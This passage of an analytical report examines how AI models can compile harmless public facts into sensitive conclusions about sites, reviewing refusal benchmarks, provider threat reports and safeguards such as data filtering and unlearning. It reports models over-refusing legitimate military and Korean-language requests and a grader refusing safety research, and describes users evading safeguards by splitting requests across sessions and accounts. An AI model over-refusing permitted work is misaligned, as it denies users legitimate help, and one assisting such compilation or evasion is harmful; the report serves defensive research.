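A model that recognized the contractor's name and treated every question about the company with suspicion might still answer all five if it considered them one at a time, because no single answer would enable anyone to do harm. A rule based on whether each answer is dangerous by itself therefore produces defensible individual decisions but a bad overall result, much as an official could correctly approve each of the two xor digits. Within one conversation, the model can at least look back at the user's earlier questions. It normally can't if the user starts a new conversation for each question or opens several accounts. Anthropic forbids people to coordinate malicious activity across multiple accounts, but it can act on that ban only after noticing that the activity is connected and malicious.

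Reading all five questions together would still not be enough to judge the danger, because it depends on facts that appear in none of them. The contractor's summer arrangements hardly matter if the military has a second reserve radar at a depot farther up the coast, but they matter a great deal if another radar on the coast has been failing every few weeks. The military knows which is true, but the user and the model may have no way to find out. These facts can also change, so the same conversation could be harmless one year and sensitive the next.

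Solving one of these problems would leave the others. A complete record of the user's questions would not include the number of reserve radars. A model that somehow had information about the shortage, but assessed each question separately, could still treat a bus timetable as safe to give out. Even a model with both the record and that information would need some reason to connect a race photograph with a radar.

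### Honest questions that models refuse

Models also refuse questions they should answer, which is a particular problem for military users. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested how often 31 public models and three military models refuse legitimate military queries, using questions developed by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The highest rate of outright refusal was 98.2%. Some models also deflected up to 21.3% of questions without openly refusing them.

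*ARMOR 2025* (2026) found almost no refusals. It tested 20 models on military questions that have correct answers, including when forces are authorized to engage a target and how they should handle detainees. The model that refused most often, Qwen 3 Next 80B, declined nine questions, or 1.7%. The few refusals tended to be on questions where a wrong decision would have serious consequences, so a model that rarely refuses could still leave a soldier without an answer when it matters.

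The two studies used different questions, which probably explains much of the difference. The veterans' study used queries about violence, terrorism and military technology, which resemble the requests that developers train models to refuse. A question about the lawful treatment of prisoners sounds more like an exam question. If models respond largely to how alarming a question sounds, they could refuse a soldier's legitimate question about explosives but answer a spy's question about a bus timetable. Neither study compared questions in this way, so this remains a guess, but such refusals would hinder legitimate users while doing little to prevent compilation.

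### Measuring refusals in both directions

A model that refused everything would look perfectly safe in a test of only harmful requests. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic. Experts wrote 500 such pairs for the public version. They also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the answer to each harmful request, such as whether it names a particular material.

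Three language models answer the grading questions and the majority decides. A model's risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers, and its over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless requests it declines. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a leaderboard that also uses an unpublished set of requests, gives these results for some older models:

| Model | Risk score | Harmless requests refused |
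|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 24.8 | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 version | 54.9 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

Among the selected models, each safer model also refused more harmless requests, but the number of extra refusals for a given reduction in risk varied greatly. Claude 4 Opus refused only slightly more harmless requests than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its risk score was less than half as high. Developers evidently have some room to reduce harmful answers without refusing many more harmless requests.

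FORTRESS is much less informative about facts. Its three domains are weapons (such as chemical and nuclear ones), political violence, and crime, with no separate domain for sensitive information about sites. Knight and colleagues also designed the grading questions to count only help "beyond what is easily accessible from other information sources or tools." This makes sense for a bomb recipe, since a model that repeats a school chemistry textbook adds little. Under that rule, each of the five Marrowick facts would score zero. The conclusion drawn from them might score higher, because the same criteria count an answer that makes harmful activity cheaper or more efficient. But each FORTRESS task is a single request, so the benchmark could detect a compilation only if the user asked for all of it at once.

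### A benchmark that includes facts about sites

In May 2026, Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute published *ROK-FORTRESS*, which extends the earlier benchmark and adds a domain called information leakage. This domain contains 94 of the benchmark's 1,235 tasks and covers military sites and critical infrastructure. The other three domains have between 370 and 389 tasks each.

The paper justifies adding the domain by suggesting that models may refuse "how-to" requests while "readily disclosing sensitive operational details" in response to factual ones. It also suggests that models may have memorized accidentally exposed documents and could act as a search engine for them. The leakage task writers were told to look for answers that would reduce the "cost, uncertainty, or time" of hostile reconnaissance or disruption. This criterion suits compilation better than asking whether a fact is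 available elsewhere, because it accounts for the effort a model saves.

The benchmark was designed mainly to test whether models behave differently in Korean and English, and with Korean and American subjects. Translators put every task into both languages and adapted country-specific tasks to the other country, for example by replacing an American institution with a comparable Korean one. Of the 94 leakage tasks, 34 have two versions and 60 have four, for a total of 308 prompts.

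The researchers tested 14 models. Five were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, five were open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, and four came from Korean developers. Each harmful task again has a harmless counterpart and up to seven yes-or-no grading questions.

Unlike FORTRESS, *ROK-FORTRESS* gives some grading questions more weight than others. Each question belongs to one of seven categories, such as identifying something sensitive, turning something into a weapon, choosing a target, or revealing when a target is exposed. Korean policy experts gave each category a weight from 1 to 3, which varies by domain. For information leakage, questions about what something is generally have a weight of 3, those about when a target is vulnerable have a weight of 2, and those about where it is have a weight of 1.

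A safe refusal scores zero. For any other answer, the score is

100 × (total weight of the questions graded "yes") ÷ (total weight of all the questions)

A model's overall score is its average score across all tasks. Suppose a task about Marrowick has three grading questions: whether the answer identifies what is in the yard (weight 3), whether it locates the yard (weight 1), and whether it reveals when nobody is there (weight 2). A model that discloses the first two items but not the third gets 4/6, or 67 out of 100.

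| What the answer discloses | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the yard and where it is | (3 + 1) ÷ 6 | 67 |
| What is in the yard and when nobody is there | (3 + 2) ÷ 6 | 83 |
| Where the yard is and when nobody is there | (1 + 2) ÷ 6 | 50 |
| All three | (3 + 1 + 2) ÷ 6 | 100 |

The score adds up what an answer discloses. The three items would score 50, 17 and 33 separately and 100 together, so the score can't measure aggregation risk, the added danger of disclosing them together. A benchmark could include a grading question about the combined conclusion, but each question would still need its own weight, and somebody would have to know the conclusion in advance.

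The weights also depend on how questions are sorted into categories, which people find difficult. For leakage, the "what" category includes the locations of military units, while the "where" category includes important bases and command centers. A question about the location of the yard could plausibly go in either. If that question had a weight of 3 instead of 1, the answer that scored 67 would score 6/8, or 75. When two people sorted a sample of grading questions into categories, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

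Most of the benchmark is still about procedures. Of the 7,440 grading questions across all four domains, 36.7% are about turning something into a weapon or putting it to harmful use, and only 2.0% are about timing. At Marrowick, most of the danger comes from timing, because the reserve radar is a weakness only when it is away and nobody can fetch it.

### What the graders could see

A panel of three language models scores how sensitive a disclosure appears, regardless of whether it is true. A separate refusal check counts obviously fake details as a refusal, so a model that invents something absurd can look safer than one that invents something convincing.

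Invented answers are a bigger problem for leakage than for the other domains, because an outsider can't tell whether a base changes its guards at six, while an expert can often tell whether a recipe would work. Models that answer from their weights alone probably lack most of the obscure details that such requests seek, so some of the disclosures that raised the scores may have been invented, and nobody has measured how many.

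Automatic grading was also less reliable for leakage than for some other domains. The researchers compared candidate graders with human experts using F1, a score that accounts for both missed disclosures and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect grader. The ten best graders averaged 0.77 on leakage, compared with 0.82 on crime and 0.87 on political violence. Only weapons had a lower average, at 0.75. One strong candidate, Claude Opus 4.5, returned usable grades for only 77% of the answers because it often refused to grade them, evidently mistaking safety research for the harm being studied.

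Overall risk scores ranged from 6 to 51, with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the lowest. Every model that scored below 15 refused at least 2% of harmless requests. Solar Open, a Korean model, refused about 19%.

Language had a large effect on harmless requests too:

| Version of the harmless request | Refused by closed models | Refused by open models |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 7.0% | 4.6% |
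| Translated into Korean | 11.3% | 5.9% |
| English, adapted to Korea | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| Korean, adapted to Korea | 14.7% | 7.9% |

A Korean user of a closed model was therefore about twice as likely to have an innocent request refused as an American asking for something similar in English. Closed models also refused more harmful requests in Korean, 68.2% compared with 61.2% in English. So some of the apparent safety in Korean is general caution, though most models also gave less harmful answers in Korean when they did not refuse.

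Names and institutions seem to have affected the models' decisions. In 1,824 cases, a model gave a safe response in one country's setting and a harmful one in the other's. A language model reviewed these cases and judged that Korean names, places or institutions had influenced the outcome in 88.5% of them. The review can't prove what caused each decision. If models rely on names to recognize a sensitive subject, they will find no name they recognize in a question about Quarry Road.

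The benchmark pairs harmful requests with harmless ones, and an ideal model refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one. This works when a reader can tell from each request alone which response is right. All five questions about Marrowick would count as harmless, so a model could score perfectly on the benchmark and still supply every part of the compilation.

### The blind spot is argued, not measured

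*ROK-FORTRESS* added its leakage domain on the idea that models refuse procedural requests more readily than factual requests about sites, but its published results don't test this. A test would require at least comparing the leakage scores with those for the other domains. Neither the paper, including its appendices, nor Scale AI's summary of it gives a leakage score for any model or for all the models together.

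For leakage, the paper reports only differences between versions. Scores were on average 12.9 points lower when a leakage request was in Korean instead of English, and 3.3 points lower when it had a Korean setting instead of an American one. The effect of language was 7.9 points for weapons, 11.2 for political violence and 12.8 for crime. A drop of 12.9 points could be from an average score of 80 to about 67, which would suggest a serious problem with factual requests, but it could equally be from 20 to about 7.

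A score can't be below zero, so if the Korean versions averaged 12.9 points less than the English ones, the English versions must have averaged at least 12.9. The models therefore appear to have disclosed some sensitive information about sites. The same reasoning gives minimum scores for the other domains, but we can't tell from these minimums which domain had the highest actual score.

The researchers had written most of the harmful requests to get past refusals, so they also tested short, plain versions of all 1,235, which are closer to how ordinary people ask questions. The models complied with only 9.6% of these on average. The advantage of Korean over English also nearly disappeared, falling from about 10 points to 0.9, which suggests that much of it came from how the original requests were written.

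The published average compliance rate of 9.6% does not show whether the models are especially weak at protecting facts about sites, because leakage accounts for only about 8% of the prompts. The models could have reached roughly that rate by answering every plain leakage request and about 2% of the rest, or by answering 9.6% of the requests in every domain.

Other researchers could narrow this down using the public release, which includes 791 of the tasks with their grading questions and harmless counterparts. Scores by domain would still be hard to interpret, because the leakage requests may be easier or harder to refuse than the others. The weights also differ between domains, so a score of 40 for leakage doesn't represent the same amount of disclosure as a score of 40 for weapons.

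A better experiment would use matched requests about invented sites. Researchers could give a model the same documents about a depot in every trial, asking in some trials for a fact, such as when the yard is empty, and in others for steps, such as how to enter it unseen. Independent experts would first confirm that the two answers would be about equally harmful. If the model refused to give the steps much more often than the facts, the difference in refusal rates would confirm the blind spot and measure its size.

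The researchers could use the same depot to test compilation directly. The user would ask for the conclusion in a single question in one set of trials, and for its parts in five harmless questions in another, within one conversation or across several. Because the researchers had invented the depot, they could also check whether each answer was correct.

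## Recorded use of deployed models to compile information

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat reports about some of the misuse they find on their services. In the cases below, users mostly compiled information about people or prepared to break into computer systems. One case involved warships, but none clearly shows a model combining public facts to reveal something sensitive about a fixed military or infrastructure site.

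Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most detail. It covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common any kind of misuse is.

### Warships, weapons and sites

In the case closest to Marrowick, a user whom Anthropic links to Iran had Claude collect and analyze public data to recommend targets among US naval forces in the region. With Claude's help, the user built a program that compiled targeting handbooks from material such as photograph captions, ship and aircraft identifiers, and a list of websites that exposed naval movements.

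This was a compilation of public facts for a hostile purpose. Anthropic doesn't report whether the handbooks were accurate or whether anyone acted on them, and it doesn't estimate the uplift in this case. Because ships move, a program that keeps checking public sources is more useful against a ship than against a depot.

Another user, based in China, studied a microwave weapon designed to stop drone swarms. The user claimed to edit an intelligence publication and lead a team of three. They drew on more than a dozen open and commercial databases, so they may have paid for some of the data. Over dozens of sessions, they tried to identify a microwave-generating device and its supplier by estimating how likely each candidate was. They also had Claude map the suppliers' reported ownership, because the supply chain was deliberately hard to trace.

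The same user drafted public disclosure requests to a foreign military's program office. The case gives some support to the mosaic theory, which assumes that adversaries look for missing pieces this way. However, Anthropic doesn't report whether the user sent the requests, received an answer or identified the right supplier.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users linked to Chinese hacking groups who asked its models for public information on US Special Operations Command, the locations of specific satellite ground terminals, and secure government networks. Someone could combine the answers, but OpenAI lists only the topics and doesn't report that anyone did. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had found North Korean groups using its Gemini model to research nuclear power plants in South Korea. This research could have been anything from reading about a plant's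 history to looking for a way in.

These cases include no confirmed compilations about fixed military or infrastructure sites. There is one if warships count as sites, and there could be as many as three if the users who asked about ground terminals and power plants also combined what they learned.

A user in China had Claude help build software for planning attacks on air defenses, then set the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic doesn't explain where the information about the targets came from, so this case is not evidence that a model compiled it from public facts and probably shouldn't be counted with the others.

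One Chinese operation collected floor plans and structural diagrams of religious venues. Another, run by a security bureau, asked for the starting point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Organizers usually publish a march's route so that people can join, but the bureau was also compiling profiles of overseas activists, which could be combined with the route to indicate where a particular person would be on a particular day.

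### Files on people

The clearest recorded compilations concern people. Four of Anthropic's cases used quite different data:

| Operation | Source of the data | What Claude did | Anthropic's view of the uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali's state intelligence service | Intercepted calls and texts, phone records and state registries | Designed and wrote the software | Served as the main engineering workforce |
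| Two Iranian security units | Tweets, state records, and identities harvested by malicious software | Wrote surveillance tools and analyzed tweets | Provided code, speed, engineering skill and analysis |
| A separate Iranian operation | Open sources, added to an existing list of targets | Helped build and run an automated profiling tool | Made collection and analysis faster |
| A Chinese religious affairs office | Social media and other sources in several languages, apparently mostly public | Translated, summarized and wrote files | Did the work of a team of analysts |

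In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. The platform can produce a file on any phone number without requiring a warrant, as the consultant requested. Models on the intelligence service's own computers write the files, so Claude did not compile the information itself. The case is strong evidence that a model can replace programmers, but it provides little evidence about the risk from public facts, because the most important data were private communications.

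The two Iranian units used both public and stolen information. One used Claude to help analyze 155,216 tweets, which produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other built a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but harvested users' identities from social networks. Both units fed a central system that stored each person's beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. A reader of the finished file might not be able to tell which facts had been public.

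The separate Iranian operation is closer to the profiling experiments, because it started with names and searched open sources for more information. It covered hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the facts were correct.

The Chinese office targeted Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners. Its files recorded details such as birth and immigration dates, along with scandals and anything else officials could use as leverage. According to Anthropic, the office had once employed many teams of analysts but now used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

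This is the closest these cases come to a comparison with and without a model. But Anthropic doesn't say how it knows the office's earlier size, how many investigations the teams used to complete, or whether the new ones are as good. Two thousand investigations a month would be about 90 each working day, and the single operator Anthropic describes running the desk could hardly have checked that many closely.

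In November 2025, Google reported that APT42, a hacking group backed by the Iranian government, had tried to build a program that answers plain-language questions about people, such as who owned a phone number or where someone had traveled. The group gave Gemini descriptions of how its databases were organized. Google doesn't say how the group obtained the data.

### Research before a break-in

Many users research an organization so they can break into its computers. They use public facts to choose a victim or write a convincing message, then steal the secret they want. This differs from Marrowick, where a reader can work out the secret without stealing anything.

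Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters. The group used Gemini to research defense and cybersecurity companies, including their technical jobs and salaries. Google acknowledges that this looks much like ordinary professional research.

Sometimes the link between the research and an attack is clearer. Google saw another group use Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials and, soon afterward, send deceptive messages to all of those accounts. The campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector.

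By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was reporting that users had asked models for detailed staff hierarchies at large companies, especially in finance, internal security and human resources. One user tried to identify the exact computer an important target owned and asked the model to find photographs of the person using it. Answering this request would involve linking several public sources, but the user's likely purpose was to prepare an attack on the computer.

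### Splitting work into harmless-looking requests

These cases also show that people already divide suspicious work into smaller pieces, as in the five questions about Marrowick. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the developer spread the work over smaller sessions. A Russian procurement manager was also hard to detect because each request for a price, a supplier or a tender document looked ordinary.

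A Russian-speaking malware developer opened a new ChatGPT account for each small improvement to a program, but OpenAI still detected the activity. Someone who split up questions about Marrowick in the same way would probably be harder to catch, because each question would be less recognizable than a fragment of malware, which can stand out if, for example, it helps a program avoid antivirus software.

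### Two ways to judge uplift

OpenAI concluded that its models had not given the Chinese hacking groups any "novel capabilities" that they could not have obtained from public resources. Google's February report likewise found that government-backed groups had not achieved breakthrough capabilities. Anthropic instead judges uplift by speed, scale and depth.

These judgments could all be correct, because they concern different questions. Anthropic's approach suits compilation better because saving someone a weekend's work on Marrowick would count under it, even if the model provided no novel capability.

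OpenAI has also described users linked to Chinese government entities who tried to profile specific targets. According to IT Brew (2025), the company reported that its models returned only public information. That is much more reassuring about the risk of models leaking secrets than about the risk of compilation, which draws on public facts.

In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but not fundamentally changing whom governments target. This fits the evidence from the Chinese office, where the targets matched the government's established priorities. However, Anthropic investigated the cases itself, and the public can't see most of the conversations behind Klein's assessment.

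### What the companies can't see or measure

The lack of confirmed cases involving fixed sites is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. If 40 people used a company's model to compile facts about military sites, and the company had a 2% chance of detecting each one, there would be a 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, chance that it detected none of them. Even if it detected someone, it might not publish the case, perhaps because describing it would draw attention to the site.

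Users can also avoid the companies by running models on their own computers. Anthropic banned the Malian consultant from Claude, but the finished platform kept working with local models. Klein told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards became too inconvenient. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasizes locally run Chinese models. Threat reports may therefore underrepresent the most security-conscious users.

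Some users divide their work among several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may choose different models for different stages of an operation, so one company may see only part of the work. Companies share some information about suspicious users, but they first have to notice the suspicious activity.

The companies also have an interest in how they present these cases. A dramatic report can make a developer seem vigilant and its models seem powerful, while a finding that a model helped little can protect the developer from blame. OpenAI had a further conflict of interest in its June 2026 report, because one of the operations it described was spreading false claims about OpenAI. The same report presents American data centers as a foundation of "democratic AI," which is also an argument for the company's business.

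Anthropic described a commercial surveillance platform for tracking social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Its description closely matches what journalists at Forbidden Stories reported in 2023 from a leaked brochure. The match makes it more likely that the operation was real, but it doesn't show how much Claude helped.

Companies also can't observe what the same users would have achieved without a model, and users who choose Claude may already be skilled investigators or programmers. In the weapons software cases, Anthropic says the users already had expertise in the hardware. A good result could therefore reflect their ability as much as the model's.

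Court records and official investigations could provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic points out that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally used recovered hardware and public sources to uncover weapons work. Investigators who seized a laptop might find the finished handbook, searches the laptop's owner made without a model, and evidence of whether anyone used the results. US Central Command's letter about commercial location data officially records a related threat, but it is too vague to show whether a language model helped anyone analyze the data.

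## Safeguards and what they cost

An agency can make compilation harder by withholding a record, a developer by leaving documents out of a model's training data, and a provider by restricting its model's answers to users. Each measure also makes the facts harder to get for people who have good reasons to want them.

### Reviewing records before release

To guard against compilation, a reviewer has to check whether a record, combined with everything already public, would make any secret easier to work out. In *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk*, Rollings and Oard (2025) point out that the cost of doing this by hand leaves large amounts of harmless material unreviewed and unreleased. They tested how well software could help.

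The US government released a 1987 message twice, with different passages blacked out. One version mentioned talks about restructuring Egypt's debt. The other included a question about whether American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear-powered. A few years earlier, a newspaper had reported that Egypt had let a nuclear-powered US Navy ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. A reader with all three pieces can infer that officials hoped to trade debt relief for passage through the canal. A reviewer can prevent this by checking how colleagues redacted the same message before, but that check doesn't help when the pieces are in different documents.

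For documents in general, Rollings and Oard treated the problem as multi-hop question answering, where each question needs facts from more than one text. They took 4,000 questions based on Wikipedia and treated each answer as a secret. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which together contained the answer. One of those two represented the record under review, and the remaining nine paragraphs represented what was already public. They deleted one sentence at a time from the record and checked whether a system that had found the secret could still find it.

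| System looking for the secret | Secrets found | One deletion could prevent it | No single deletion could |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,370 | 990 | 1,380 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,935 | 1,032 | 903 |
| Beam Retriever, built for such questions | 2,722 | 639 | 2,083 |

A deletion could fail because the system could already produce the answer unaided, because the public paragraphs were enough to infer it, or because several sentences in the record revealed the same thing. Some of the failures in the table therefore involve secrets that no reviewer could have protected by editing the record.

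Reviewers also don't know which system an adversary will use. When the researchers deleted the sentences that GPT-4o had depended on, they stopped Beam Retriever in only 45% of the cases where one deletion could have worked. A reviewer who looks only for the secret can also miss the sentence that reveals it, since deleting a sentence that contained the secret answer worked in only 34% of those cases.

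In a second experiment, Rollings and Oard used a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, such as an actor and a film. They hid 150 links and treated a third of the rest as awaiting release. Three programs ranked each hidden link against 100 false ones, scoring 1 for ranking it first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. The best program averaged 0.395. Removing the single most helpful link awaiting release lowered that average by only 0.012.

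The simplest program was the worst at finding secrets, but removing the links it chose gave the best protection against the strongest program. This achieved 77% of the possible reduction, mainly because the simplest program found links to remove for many more secrets. The result changed when the researchers chose secrets that clustered together, as real ones might, so an agency can't choose a program only by how well it guesses secrets.

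All of these tests start from a list of secrets. The Marrowick contractor knows that the reserve radar matters, so it could check its job advert and tender against what is already public. If it found a problem, it might be able to fix it with vaguer but true wording. The council has no list to check the planning notice against, and telling every council, newspaper and bus company what to protect would spread the secret. This kind of review therefore suits agencies that guard their own secrets.

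Even for them, it offers no guarantee against systems that nobody has tested, as Rollings and Oard acknowledge. But they argue that review backlogs are growing and that imperfect help may still be useful. An agency that can check records faster might also release more of them.

### Redactions that a model might guess

Adam Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, expects AI to help both the officials who release records and the adversaries who read them. The State Department has trained models on its reviewers' past decisions and used them to review more than 450,000 diplomatic cables. But Klein, who once chaired the US government's privacy oversight board, argues that a foreign intelligence service could train a model on leaked, stolen and declassified documents to guess redacted text, using the length of each redaction as a clue. Documents that exist in both redacted and full versions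 would be especially useful, because the model could learn from the correct answers.

Klein concedes that most of the guesses might be wrong, but thinks analysts could discard those and benefit from the rest. He doesn't report a test of this. Officials could test it more easily than most predictions about adversaries, because they have the full text and can score a model's guesses in private. Klein recommends that agencies do this before they release anything.

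Klein also suggests copying two Canadian oversight bodies, which replace secret passages with a general description in square brackets, such as "[*specific activity*]". This hides the length of the passage, but readers no longer see the original document and have to trust whoever wrote the description. He would have the court or committee that wrote the document also write the description, and the agency would check only that the description is unclassified.

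A document that passes such a test today may not be safe from next year's models, and an agency can't take back what it has released. But taken to its conclusion, that argument would justify withholding almost anything. Klein rejects a large cut in openness because he thinks the loss of public trust would be intolerable.

### The dispute over freedom-of-information requests

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) doesn't require people to say why they want a record, a rule known as the "blind requester" principle. In her graduate thesis, *Leaving the FOIA Window Open*, Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, argues that sophisticated actors exploit this rule, using bulk requests and strategic lawsuits to reconstruct law enforcement databases. Seldon reports in *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*, an article for Homeland Security Today,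 that Simmons proposes updating the FOIA process, applying existing federal data protection practices, and using AI to assess the risk of each release.

The concern is plausible, since an agency that answers each request separately has the same difficulty as a chatbot that answers each question separately. But Seldon's article gives no example of anyone reconstructing a database this way. Asking requesters for their reasons would also do little to stop a foreign service, which could lie or send someone else. And it would force journalists to reveal what they were investigating.

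Others want AI to make records easier to get. Baron and Wilczek (2026) speculate in *FOIA's Future* that AI agents could transform the experience of requesting records over the coming decades. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AI and FOIA* praises "release to one, release to all", under which an agency publishes for everyone what it gives to one requester. Publishing the records makes them easier for a search agent to find, but it also prevents someone who files many strategic requests from keeping the results to themselves and lets outsiders see what has accumulated. The federal FOIA advisory committee considered AI and voted for further study instead of specific recommendations.

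Any new check also has to fit into an overloaded system. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that Washington Post journalists examined 339 active lawsuits over records and found 26 in which agencies said they lacked the staff to meet deadlines. Software might save staff some time, but a critic quoted by FedScoop's Lindsey Wilkinson said AI "simply cannot make" the decisions the act requires. An agency might also treat every connection a model suggests as a reason to refuse a request, unless courts made the agency name the secret and the other pieces of information that would help reveal it.

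This conflict is older than language models. In *The Freedom of Information Act Post-9/11*, Uhl (2003) wrote about how to balance the public's right to know against the protection of infrastructure.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by removing documents before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 technical papers, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8% of the total. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document. In the other version, they used a small classifier to recheck flagged documents for the last part of training and restored those it classified as harmless.

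The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered text. On questions designed to prevent guessing, these models did about as well as chance, with no apparent loss of knowledge about other subjects. Even after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, they still did worse than an unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had usually failed after a few hundred such steps.

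The models were small and the tests were multiple-choice, but this is good evidence that filtering works for a defined technical subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents. Facts about a depot may seem to fit that description, since they are precise and appear on only a few pages.

Those pages are hard to find. Papers on viruses share a vocabulary, so a list of terms can catch most of them. The Marrowick bus timetable uses the same words as every other bus timetable, so a filter's designers would need to know in advance that this one matters. Removing every timetable, planning notice and local newspaper would damage the model and still miss other kinds of document that turn out to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists cost, filtering errors and damage to data quality among the problems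 of filtering even where the target is clearer.

Filtering could also miss facts that a model infers. Researchers have shown that a model can identify a city from distances alone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from harmless documents that pass a filter. This is probably a minor concern for site details, though, because models rarely retain facts that appear on one or two pages.

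Search is a much larger gap. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions and the paper abstracts that contained the answers, and the models did well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, draws the same conclusion about models that can retrieve material online. Another technique, circuit breaking, trains a model to process dangerous text badly even when someone supplies it. This blocked many of the answers, but combining further training with supplied text defeated it in every model. The technique would also be hard to use at Marrowick, since passengers need a model that can read bus timetables.

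### Making a model forget

Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove some of its knowledge. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider it most promising for specific, identifiable data, such as one person's records. They are less hopeful about using it to remove dangerous abilities, because a model may rebuild them from its remaining harmless knowledge.

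The same can happen with single facts. Removing the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano from a model might leave in place the facts that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters, from which the removed fact can be inferred. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) removed 200 encyclopedia facts from two small models. They then gave a stronger model the related facts that remained in each small model and had it rate how confidently it could infer the removed fact. When they took these inferences into account, the measured success of removal fell by at least 20% in most tests and by more than 30% in over half.

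A developer can remove the supporting facts as well. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried this with 100 facts about the characters in the Harry Potter novels. Their score for forgetting is 0 if the model's knowledge of the supporting facts is unchanged, and 1 if every chain leading to the target has been broken. With one unlearning method and the model Gemma 4 31B, they got these results:

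| What the researchers removed | Forgetting score | Nearby questions answered as before |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 facts only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Also every supporting fact they found | 1.00 | 20% |
| Also a selected few supporting facts | 0.58 | 84% |

To choose the few facts to remove, the researchers looked for the set that would break every chain they had found with the least loss. This is the same idea as withholding two items from a database when every sensitive set includes at least one of them. The method worked better on a second model, where the score was 0.88 and the model answered 89% of nearby questions as before. But as the number of facts to forget rose from 50 to 200, the average score on that model fell from 0.99 to 0.73. A country with thousands of sensitive sites would need to remove far more than 200 facts.

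A developer also has to know each fact to remove it, and anyone who kept the old version of a downloadable model could compare it with the new one to see what was removed. Removing everything that supports an inference can mean removing far too much. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of deleting all high school chemistry. It also notes that users can put missing information back through their prompts. At Marrowick, a user could do this by uploading the five items, and a search agent would find them without the upload.

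### Rules for factual requests

Safeguards that act when a user asks a question can cover all of these routes, because they apply to the answer wherever its facts came from. Most published rules give little guidance on facts about sites. A better rule could depend on how narrowly the answer identifies a place or time, whether it describes the present or near future, and whether it joins facts that no source has joined.

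| Request | Precise | Timely | Combines facts | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do coastal radars work? | No | No | No | Answer |
| When does the Quarry Road bus run? | Yes | Yes | No | Answer |
| How often was the coast's reserve radar away ten years ago? | Yes | No | Yes | Answer |
| Does the coast have enough reserve radars? | No | Yes | Yes | Answer in general terms |
| On which days this summer can nobody fetch the reserve radar? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Discuss the problem without giving dates |

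A rule that added up points for each quality would rate the bus timetable as fairly risky, because it is precise and current. A rule that required all three qualities before the model withheld anything would avoid this, and would also allow partial answers. For example, the model could tell someone writing about poor planning that the coast depends on one reserve radar, but not list the weekends when the coast is unguarded.

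A user who knows what to ask could still get the parts separately. Nobody has published a trial of such a rule, so developers would have to test whether models can apply it consistently.

### Reviewing conversations and accounts

A provider can catch some of those divided requests by reviewing a user's questions together. Suppose one user in 100,000 is investigating the Marrowick depot for a hostile purpose and is three times as likely as anyone else to ask each of the five innocent questions. Asking one of them raises the chance that a user is hostile from 1 to about 3 in 100,000. If the questions are independent, asking all five multiplies the chance by 3⁵, or 243, to about 1 in 400.

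Asking all five questions is therefore much stronger evidence than asking any one of them, but about 399 of every 400 users who do so are still innocent. They might be moving to Marrowick for work or writing a local history. A provider that banned them all would do a great deal of harm to stop one person. It could more reasonably have the model answer more cautiously, or look for stronger evidence, such as a request to combine the answers or a list of many similar depots.

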